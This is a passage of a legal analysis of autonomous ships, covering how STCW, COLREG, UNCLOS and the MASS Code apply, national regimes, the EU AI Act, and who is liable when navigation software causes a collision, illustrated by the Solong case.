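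The STCW regulation on trials is harder to apply to a ship with nobody on board. It refers to alternative ways of performing "specific duties", a phrase that may not cover replacing every watchkeeper at once. IMO's 1996 call to stop trials with a sole look-out at night also shows that the committee can stop supporting a trial even when its early results are good. A trial under STCW does not exempt the ship from COLREG.

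### COLREG and UNCLOS

COLREG gives States almost no power to exempt ships from its rules, and the narrow exemptions it allows do not cover the look-out or the steering rules. Rule 1(b) lets the authority for a harbour, river or similar waters make special rules, which must follow COLREG as closely as possible. A port could use this power to set aside a channel for autonomous ferries, but a flag State cannot use it on the open sea. A flag State that accepts cameras as the look-out is therefore interpreting Rule 5, and its approval will not make the look-out lawful if a court disagrees.

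UNCLOS contains no exemptions for autonomous ships either. Article 94(5) requires flag States to conform to generally accepted international regulations, procedures and practices when they regulate manning, qualifications and the prevention of collisions. Lawyers generally take that phrase to include the main rules of SOLAS, STCW and COLREG. A flag State that grants an exemption not provided for in one of these treaties therefore breaches UNCLOS as well as that treaty. A trial that follows regulation I/13 is not a breach, because the accepted rules allow it. If another State has clear grounds to think that a flag State lacks proper control of a ship, it may report this to the flag State, which must then investigate.

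| Change | Best route today | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Technology replaces the second person on the bridge at night | Permission, as an STCW trial | Coastal States may object |
| Sensors and software keep the whole look-out | Interpretation of Rule 5 | A court may insist on human senses |
| An officer keeps the watch from shore | Interpretation of STCW | The detailed standards place the officer on the bridge |
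| An officer on board is on call | Permission, as an STCW trial | Rule 5 still applies while the bridge is empty |
| No person has the watch | Amendment of STCW | A trial of "specific duties" hardly covers it |
| The master commands from shore | Interpretation of STCW and UNCLOS | National law may require a master on board |
| Software is the master | Amendment of STCW and probably UNCLOS | States could hardly agree on a change to UNCLOS |

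### The legal weight of the MASS Code

The Code does not give the Administration a new power to waive existing requirements. An owner might infer that it replaces STCW on an uncrewed ship, because it applies when the Administration finds compliance with other instruments "impracticable or insufficient".

The rest of the Code conflicts with that reading, because IMO adopted the Code by resolution as a supplement to the treaties and did not use the procedure for amending them. The finding of impracticability therefore determines only when the Code applies, and an Administration that wants to depart from a treaty must still find the authority to do so in that treaty.

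If a ship complies with SOLAS by applying the Code, the Administration should record the resulting exemptions or equivalents on the ship's SOLAS certificates. There is no matching provision for STCW or COLREG. The record attached to the new certificate has a table for "authorized MASS-related deviations from applicable rules and regulations", with columns for the rule and the alternative but none for the provision that authorises the deviation. An Administration would do well to add one, because entering "STCW VIII/2" in the rule column does not give it the power to depart from that rule.

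Paragraph 16.4 allows each of the four navigation sub-functions to be autonomous. Its detailed provisions on a sub-function apply only if the owner plans to automate that sub-function or operate it remotely. Under paragraph 16.2, the ship should still comply with COLREG and the navigation rules of SOLAS, whatever the owner chooses.

The provisions on situational awareness call for continuous monitoring of all information necessary for safe navigation and a prediction of what will happen next, but they do not mention sight or hearing. On a generous reading, a ship with only radar and AIS might satisfy them. However, paragraph 16.2 also applies Rule 5, which requires a look-out by sight and hearing. Rule 5 would still apply if an Administration waived the whole of chapter 16, because COLREG binds the ship independently of the Code.

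The provisions on collision avoidance are closer to the existing law. The system should make timely decisions based on an assessment of the risk, and avoid creating another situation with an intolerable risk. If the navigation system fails, there should be another safe way to operate the ship. On a ship with no one aboard, that means a second system or a person ashore with a working link to the ship.

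The Code's main legal value today is probably as evidence. Equivalents under SOLAS and trials under STCW both depend on a finding of equal safety, and a State that has followed the Code can document how it reached that finding. This makes the State's use of its existing powers much easier to defend, although following the Code does not give the State a power it lacks.

### From application to certificate

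The approval process follows IMO's older guidelines on alternatives and equivalents, which States already use for unusual ship designs. It has five steps, and some of them may run at the same time:

1. In the preliminary design, the applicant describes the intended operation and submits a high-level risk assessment.
2. For preliminary approval, the applicant adds a full risk assessment, a division of tasks between people and systems, an analysis of departures from existing rules, and a test plan.
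3. The applicant tests the systems and the ship. The plan should cover faults, fallback states, and incorrect or unexpected inputs.
4. For final approval, the applicant summarises why the design is equivalent to a conventional one and declares that it meets the agreed requirements.
5. During operation, the ship observes any conditions of its approval, and changes to the concept lead to a new assessment of the parts they affect.

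The Administration, or a classification society acting for it, then issues a MASS Safety Certificate. The certificate supplements the ordinary SOLAS certificates and lapses if the ship changes flag. The new flag State must satisfy itself that the ship complies, so an owner cannot rely on a lenient State's approval when moving the ship to a stricter register. If one State refuses approval, the owner can still apply to another, which may accept different criteria.

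A remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. According to DNV's *IMO MSC 111*, the flag administrations of those ships certify the centre. A centre with ships under three flags therefore deals with three Administrations, and all three must approve its joint watchkeeping plan. The centre may be in a fourth State, which has no role of its own in this process. A flag State has no general right to send inspectors into an office abroad, but it can refuse the certificate if the company does not let them in.

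### Eight national regimes

A flag State has the most freedom over small ships and local voyages, where the treaties impose the fewest requirements. STCW does not cover ships that stay in or close to sheltered waters, and SOLAS lets an Administration decide how far many of the navigation rules apply to ships under 500 gross tonnage on domestic voyages. COLREG makes no such exception for small or local vessels. The STCW and SOLAS exceptions help to explain why so many early projects involve fjords, short coastal routes and small craft.

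States differ most on whether the bridge may be empty. The Norwegian Maritime Authority decides case by case. Its 2020 guidance on unmanned and partly unmanned operation relies on the same IMO guidelines on equivalents as the MASS Code. In the United Kingdom, the third edition of the Workboat Code, in force since December 2023, covers remotely operated vessels under 24 metres with nobody on board. Larger ships need individual approval. A French ordinance of October 2021 recognises autonomous ships, with or without seafarers on board, and small "maritime drones" that carry nobody.

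South Korea's act on autonomous ships took effect in January 2025 and allows exemptions from domestic safety and crewing laws in designated waters. Japan has so far approved navigation systems on ships that keep their crews. China's maritime safety administration issued interim rules in 2023 for ships that test autonomous navigation, but these rules do not give ships general permission to sail without a crew.

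The United States gives its regulator the least discretion. Federal law requires an inspected, self-propelled ship of 1,000 gross tons or more to have a licensed master and three licensed mates, or two mates on voyages of less than 400 miles. On most merchant ships over 100 gross tons, the licensed officers must be divided at sea into at least three watches that take turns on duty. Congress set these numbers, so the Coast Guard cannot approve a cargo ship with no crew aboard simply because it meets the MASS Code. In 2022 Congress authorised a pilot programme for remote and autonomous operation of vessels that recover space-launch equipment at sea, but the programme does not cover ordinary cargo ships.

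Whether a person must keep watch depends less on the country. All eight States are parties to STCW, so a person must keep watch on an international voyage unless the ship is taking part in a trial. In local waters, the British rules for workboats still assume a remote operator, and a vessel that navigates with nobody operating it would need separate approval. South Korea's exemptions might go further within the designated waters, but they do not bind any other State that the ship visits.

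None of the eight States has made software a master. In the UK's Merchant Shipping Act 1995, "master" includes every person, except a pilot, who has "command or charge of a ship". American law refers to the "individual having command". Neither definition specifies where that person must be. Belgium's answer to the CMI questionnaire was based on legislation that a new shipping code replaced in September 2020, so an owner who wants a remote operator as master should check that answer against the new code.

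### When the ship enters another State's waters

A flag State's approval does not oblige other States to admit the ship to their ports. A port State may set conditions of entry, such as having a crew on board before the ship reaches the harbour. Its inspectors can also check a visiting ship against SOLAS and STCW and detain it if it is unsafe. SOLAS obliges them to accept certificates issued under it, but the MASS Safety Certificate is not one of these.

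Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through the territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. UNCLOS does not make that right depend on having a crew on board. Under article 21(2), a coastal State may not apply its own rules on design, construction, manning or equipment to foreign ships unless those rules give effect to generally accepted international rules. It therefore cannot set its own minimum crew for autonomous ships, but it may apply the STCW duty to be present on the bridge, which is a generally accepted rule.

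A coastal State that rejects a bridge on shore could treat the ship as improperly manned, even though the flag State accepts that arrangement. The coastal State would find it harder to turn the ship away for that reason alone, because poor manning is not among the activities that make passage non-innocent under article 19.

Friedman also objects that a ship could lose its right of passage because its sensors might gather sensitive information by accident, or its systems might interfere with the coastal State's communications. The concern is reasonable for a ship that films in every direction and keeps the data for a month. But the two relevant items in article 19 cover acts "aimed at" collecting information or interfering with communications, so they do not clearly cover accidents. The coastal State would have to rely on the article's general test, which is whether the passage prejudices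 its peace, good order or security.

IMO reports that during the debate in May 2026, one State reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its "jurisdictional waters". That right is uncontroversial in ports and other internal waters. If the phrase includes the exclusive economic zone, which can extend 200 miles from the coast, the claim is much harder to reconcile with UNCLOS, because ships of all States have freedom of navigation there. Coastal States also have less control in international straits, where they may not suspend transit passage.

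IMO's resolution leaves these disputes unsettled. It urges governments to facilitate the safe operation of autonomous ships that comply with the Code, together with any additional measures necessary within their jurisdictions. Friedman, who worked from a draft, reads this as asking coastal States to admit the ships to their territorial waters. The adopted wording does not mention territorial waters, and the reference to additional measures gives a cautious State considerable scope to impose its own requirements. An owner can cite the resolution when arguing for admission, but it gives no right of entry.

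Some delegations were unsure whether the flag State or the coastal State should issue the provisional certificate for a ship under test. Under the adopted Code, the Administration, and so the flag State, issues it, but the Code does not settle whether the test may take place in another State's waters. Innocent passage must be continuous and expeditious, and research activities are incompatible with it. A ship that spends a week off a foreign coast practising avoidance manoeuvres is not in passage, so it needs the coastal State's consent.

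### The EU AI Act

Owners and manufacturers in the European Union also have to consider the AI Act of 2024. Unlike the MASS Code, the Act distinguishes between kinds of software. It covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, which includes trained neural networks. A simple planner that only follows rules written by people probably falls outside it.

The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, including some safety components of products that need an outside assessment under other EU laws. The Marine Equipment Directive is one of those laws, but most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly to equipment it covers. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account, including those on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, when it adopts technical specifications and testing standards for marine equipment. Manufacturers would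 therefore meet these requirements mainly by following future marine standards.

A complete navigation system may not reach even that point. The directive covers equipment that needs a flag State's approval under the international conventions, such as radar. No convention yet requires a ship to carry an autonomous navigation system, so the directive may cover the radar but not the network that interprets its echoes. The Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes safety components in road traffic management but does not mention shipping.

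In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The delay would make little difference to ships, because most of those duties do not apply directly to marine equipment. The planned SOLAS chapter on autonomous ships could matter more. If it requires flag States to approve navigation systems as equipment, the directive could cover those systems, and the Commission would have to consider human oversight when it sets the tests.

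## Who is at fault when no person made the decision

A flag State's permission to leave the bridge empty does not settle who pays, or who stands trial, if the ship hits something. Liability for a collision depends on fault. Under the 1910 Collision Convention, which many shipping States have joined but the United States has not, a ship at fault is liable for the damage, and if two ships are at fault, each is liable in proportion to its fault. If the collision was an accident, or nobody can establish its cause, the owners bear their own losses.

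Shipowners are rarely on board, so their liability is usually vicarious: they answer for the negligence of the master and crew even if the owners did nothing wrong themselves. According to Carey (2023, *Contractual and tortious maritime liability regimes and the introduction of autonomous vessels*), a court starts by establishing which "human agencies" were responsible and whether their faults can be attributed to the shipowner. If software chose the course, the court may find no person whose fault it can attribute to the owner.

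The law can give duties to something that cannot be blamed as a person can. It gives them to companies all the time, though a company cannot feel guilt or go to prison. This works because a company has money and acts through people whose conduct a court can examine. Software has neither, and Carey sees no sense in treating it as the owner's agent unless it can compensate the owner for its mistakes. The practical issue is therefore whether the law makes some person or company answer for the software as it would for an officer.

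### The master of the *Solong*

The *Solong*'s collision with the anchored tanker *Stena Immaculate* in March 2025 shows how the law deals with an ordinary human failure. The *Solong*'s master, Vladimir Motin, was keeping watch alone. An able seaman, Mark Pernia, was on standby as look-out, but Motin never called him to the bridge. Visibility in the area varied between 0.25 and 2 nautical miles, according to gCaptain's *Solong and Stena Immaculate Interim Report*. Riviera reports that the tanker's second officer was on a 12-hour anchor watch.

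The tanker would have appeared on the *Solong*'s radar about 9.5 miles away, 37 minutes before the collision. The *Solong* kept its course and hit the tanker's side at 16 knots, killing Pernia, who was greasing equipment at the bow.

In February 2026 a jury convicted Motin of gross negligence manslaughter. Motin claimed to have watched the tanker throughout, tried to turn when one mile away from it, and mistaken the autopilot for manual steering because of a sticker on a button. The judge in *R v Vladimir Motin*, Baker (2026), rejected this account and thought it more likely that Motin had kept no proper look-out for about 45 minutes and noticed the tanker only at or just before impact.

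Motin's own account would have led to a longer sentence, because a master who saw the tanker and sailed on without sounding the alarm would have been more reckless than one who never saw it.

Baker sentenced Motin to six years. In his sentencing remarks, he criticised Motin for routinely sailing without the bridge watch alarm, but he did not find that the alarm would have prevented the collision. An officer who is awake but not looking can keep resetting the alarm.

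The same judge decided part of the civil dispute in May. *MS "Solong" Schiffahrtsgesellschaft mbH & Co KG & Anor v Samskip Multimodal* (Baker, 2026) records that the owners conceded their master's gross failure but asked to limit what they would pay. A 1976 convention lets shipowners cap their liability at an amount based on the ship's size. They lose the cap only if they personally caused the loss on purpose, or recklessly and knowing that such a loss would probably result, so the master's conduct does not count, however bad it was.

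Baker found no basis for alleging that senior managers had known of dangerous practices on board, and upheld the cap on liability. The Maritime Executive's *UK Permits Liabilities Limitation in Solong-Stena Immaculate 2025 Allision* puts the cap at around $20 million, which all the claimants must share.

### The same collision with an algorithm on watch

Suppose instead that the *Solong* has no crew aboard, its master is ashore, and software navigates. The radar picks up the tanker, but the software discards the echo. If the software is pre-programmed, it does this because an engineer wrote a filter that removes stationary echoes to reduce clutter. In learned software, a network trained mostly on moving ships gives the echo too low a score to count as a vessel. No alarm sounds, and the collision kills a seaman on the tanker's deck.

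**The master ashore** is at fault only if a competent master would have acted differently, for example by checking whether the system could detect anchored ships before approving a route past an anchorage. A manual might mention the filter, but only test results would show the network's weakness, and the master may never have received them. Muting the alarms would be a serious breach but not a cause of this collision, because no alarm would have sounded anyway.

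A manslaughter conviction would require much more, including a serious and obvious risk of death. A master who was asleep under an arrangement the flag State had approved would probably have committed no crime.

**A remote operator** who was watching the radar picture and missed the echo for half an hour would be in much the same position as Motin. The kind of software makes little difference here. If the operator was watching three ships, some of the blame may belong to the company that assigned all three. An operator on call who received no alarm did nothing wrong.

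Many owners will hire a separate company to run the remote operations centre. Carey concludes that the owner would be liable for that company's employees because the company is the owner's agent, but a 1947 case that Carey discusses makes this less certain. A harbour board lent a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, and the driver injured someone. The House of Lords held the board liable because it still controlled how the driver worked the crane. A remote operations company also controls how its operators work, so a court might hold that company liable, and the owner liable only if it chose the company carelessly.

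**The owner** would be at fault for ignoring reports of missed ships, delaying an important update or sending the ship outside its operational envelope. But an owner who bought a certified system and followed the manual may have done none of these things. Carey argues that if the developer was negligent, the owner would be liable only for failing to take care in choosing the developer. The tanker's owners would then be worse off than if a negligent human had been on watch.

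A court could avoid this result in two ways. The 1910 convention refers to the fault of "vessels", so the court could ask whether the ship's conduct met the standard of good seamanship, without first looking for a careless person. It could also infer negligence from the accident itself. Under a rule of evidence from 1863, which Carey thinks could be useful here, a court may do this when something under the defendant's management causes an accident that proper care normally prevents. An obvious example is a ship that drives into an anchored tanker at full speed. The inference would be much weaker after a collision among three ships in fog, which careful officers might also have failed to prevent.

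**The developer** would be at fault for careless design or testing. According to Carey, it cannot use the owner's liability cap, because it supplies a product and is not someone for whose acts the owner is responsible. Claimants who can recover only a share of $20 million from the owner therefore have a good reason to sue the developer for the rest. Owners may sue too. The owners and operators of the *Dali*, the container ship that destroyed a bridge in Baltimore in 2024, have sued its builder, Hyundai Heavy Industries. The Maritime Executive's *US Court Says Dali Lawsuit Against Hyundai Should Be Heard Elsewhere* reports that the builder won a decision in August 2026, but only on where the case should be heard.

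The certifier is the hardest defendant to hold liable. In 1995 the House of Lords held that a classification society owed no duty of care to the owners of lost cargo, although its surveyor had let a cracked ship sail. French courts were stricter with the society that certified the tanker *Erika*, which broke up off Brittany in 1999. A certifier could have read the filter in the code, but with the network, any fault would lie in the choice of tests. Tests that included no anchored ships would be difficult to defend.

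### Foreseeing and proving the error

The two versions of the software differ most in what the tanker's owners would have to prove against the developer.

| Point to prove | Filter for stationary echoes | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Why the ship kept its course | One line of code discarded the echo | The network scored the echo too low |
| That the developer should have foreseen it | An engineer decided to discard such echoes | Anchored ships were rare in the training data, and the developer could have checked |
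| That reasonable care would have prevented it | Change the line and rerun the approach | Retrain and rerun, though other behaviour may change as well |

English negligence law generally requires people to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it comes about. This weakens the argument, which developers of learned systems may make, that nobody could have foreseen what the network would do. Ships anchor off ports every day, and any developer can foresee that a system might fail to detect one. The argument is stronger for a rare combination of events, such as smoke from a burning ship hiding a second ship.

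Carey also believes it will be impossible to find out why a self-learning system made its decision, and compares the system to a dog that can't be asked why it bit someone. But investigators can use the records described earlier to put a network, unlike a dog, through the same encounter again, changing one detail at a time. If the ship turns away when they give the simulated tanker a speed of one knot, they have good evidence that the network ignored the tanker because it was stationary. That may be enough for a court deciding on negligence, which mainly needs to know what failed and whether better testing would have revealed it.

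Carey's point is stronger for a network that keeps learning at sea, since the version that caused the collision may no longer exist.

### What the logs can prove

Paragraph 9.10 of the MASS Code would help with much of this. Besides the record of automated decisions described earlier, IMO wants data stored on board to survive an incident and every autonomous ship to meet the SOLAS requirements for voyage data recorders. Baker had to infer what Motin had seen from his inaction for a full minute after the impact, his remarks to the chief engineer and his wife's messages. With a log, investigators could tell within minutes whether the software had detected the tanker.

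Logs are less useful for proving what the owner knew. The best evidence would be records of earlier voyages on which the software passed too close to anchored ships. Under the Code, an owner has to keep data for only 30 days, while the 1910 convention gives claimants two years to sue. Unless somebody reports a close pass promptly, its record may be gone long before a collision. An Administration could require owners to keep the data on close passes for several years, which would take little storage.

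The Code also provides for the Administration and marine investigators to receive the logs on request, but does not mention the other ship's owner. The investigators' conclusions may not help that owner much either. In September 2025 a crew transfer vessel with six people on board collided with the *X18*, an uncrewed survey vessel less than five metres long, in a wind farm off the English coast. Nobody was hurt, but the *X18* sank. According to MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026), the investigation is complete and a full report will follow. Under British regulations, such a report is inadmissible in proceedings about liability unless the chief inspector or a court decides otherwise. Claimants will usually have to obtain the logs through the court.

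Evidence of what the owner knew can affect whether the liability cap applies. Baker accepted that an owner might lose the cap by continuing to employ a master known to navigate dangerously, if the owner realised that a collision would probably result. The same reasoning should apply to directors who keep using software they know is dangerous. They need not know which ship will be hit, since Baker held that expecting that type of loss is enough.

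"Probably" is still a high threshold. Suppose the directors know that a flaw gives each of their 200 ships a 1% chance of a collision in a year. A claimant would point to the 87% chance of at least one collision in the fleet, and the owner to the 1% chance for the ship that collided. The owner would probably win, because the liability cap applies to each ship separately and governments have agreed that it should be "virtually unbreakable".

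### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, the owner pays for the damage whether or not anybody was careless. Carey recommends it for ships that navigate without human control, with the owner and not the developer as the person who pays, and with a cap in return. Carey draws partly on five reasons given by the legal scholar Bariş Soyer:

- Dividing the fault among the companies behind complex software would be slow and expensive.
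- The software may reflect its designer's ethical choices, which a court would find hard to judge as fault.
- A system that learns may depart from what its designer intended.
- The public may accept an unfamiliar risk more readily if compensation is certain.
- Negligence law has always changed with the society it serves.

The first reason is the most persuasive. The tanker's owners should not have to work through the contracts among an owner, an operations company and three software suppliers before anyone pays them. That owner chose the suppliers, profits from the ship and can insure it. Strict liability also has precedents in shipping. Shipowners already bear it for oil pollution, and under a 2002 protocol, carriers bear it, with a few exceptions, for passengers killed or injured in shipping incidents, up to 250,000 units of account per passenger.

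Carey uses "strict liability" in two senses. At first, it covers even a pure accident. Later, it means that the owner is liable unless it shows that it did not cause the loss. An owner whose ship collided after being disabled by a freak wave might escape liability under the second sense but not the first.

Collisions also differ from oil spills because both sides are usually engaged in the same risky activity. Carey cites an example from the maritime lawyer Nicholas Healy, in which a fishing vessel is 20% to blame for a collision with a supertanker. The supertanker suffers $10 million of damage and the fishing vessel $200,000. Under the present rule, the fishing vessel's owner owes $2 million and the tanker's owner $160,000. If each were strictly liable for all the other's damage, the fishing vessel's owner would owe $10 million, although the tanker was mostly to blame.

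Carey would apply strict liability only to autonomous ships, so this would happen mainly when two of them collide. But the owner of a small crewless vessel like the *X18* could also face an enormous bill if a ship with a careless crew ran into it. A workable rule would have to reduce the owner's payment by the other ship's share of the fault.

Carey also acknowledges that strict liability for owners may be unjust when a crew on board could not have prevented the collision either, and that it could weaken developers' incentive to take care. Owners could, however, recover what they pay from the developers if the supply contract allows it.

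The 1910 convention is a further obstacle because it makes those who suffer losses in an accidental collision bear them, and it abolishes legal presumptions of fault. A member State would need a new treaty to impose strict liability, or a statutory presumption of fault, on collisions between its own ships and those of other member States.

For damage to ships, a simpler solution is to make owners liable for the mistakes of navigation software. Britain already makes them liable for the mistakes of a compulsory pilot, whom the ship is legally required to take, and Parliament could extend that rule to software. A court would ask whether the ship did what a competent officer would have done, and divide the loss accordingly. This keeps the fault standard and treats crewed and autonomous ships equally. Strict liability makes more sense for people killed or injured on other vessels, who had no part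 in the navigation and cannot easily afford years of litigation about software.

### The EU's new rules on defective software

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 already provides some of this protection. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of negligence. If technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The court can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. These provisions would help most with learned systems. The directive also expressly takes into account a product's ability to keep learning.

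The directive only helps individuals, however. The family of the seaman killed on the tanker could claim against the developer, but the company that owned the tanker could not, because the directive excludes companies' losses and property used exclusively for professional purposes. It applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026, so systems sold before then fall under the older rules, which did not clearly cover software. It is not part of English law, and after a collision on the high seas the parties may first have to argue about which country's law governs the claim.

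### What the law of fault encourages

The law of fault does not forbid owners to replace the bridge team, but nobody wrote it with that possibility in mind, and it mostly makes no provision for the change. This can favour owners who make it. Suppose a fleet has ten collisions a year, and claimants can prove negligence by its officers in eight of them. Software then takes over and causes the same ten collisions, but claimants can prove negligence by the owner in only three. The owner now pays for five fewer collisions, although the ships are no safer. Unless courts treat the software's mistakes as the ship's fault, owners benefit financially from replacing the people whom a court could blame.

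The incentive may be the opposite for damage to cargo on the owner's own ship. Under the rules that govern most sea carriage, an owner is not liable to cargo owners for negligent navigation by the master, crew, pilot or the owner's other servants, but software is none of these. An owner who replaces the officer of the watch with software may therefore lose this defence and instead have to show that it and its suppliers took proper care to make the ship, including its software, fit for the voyage.
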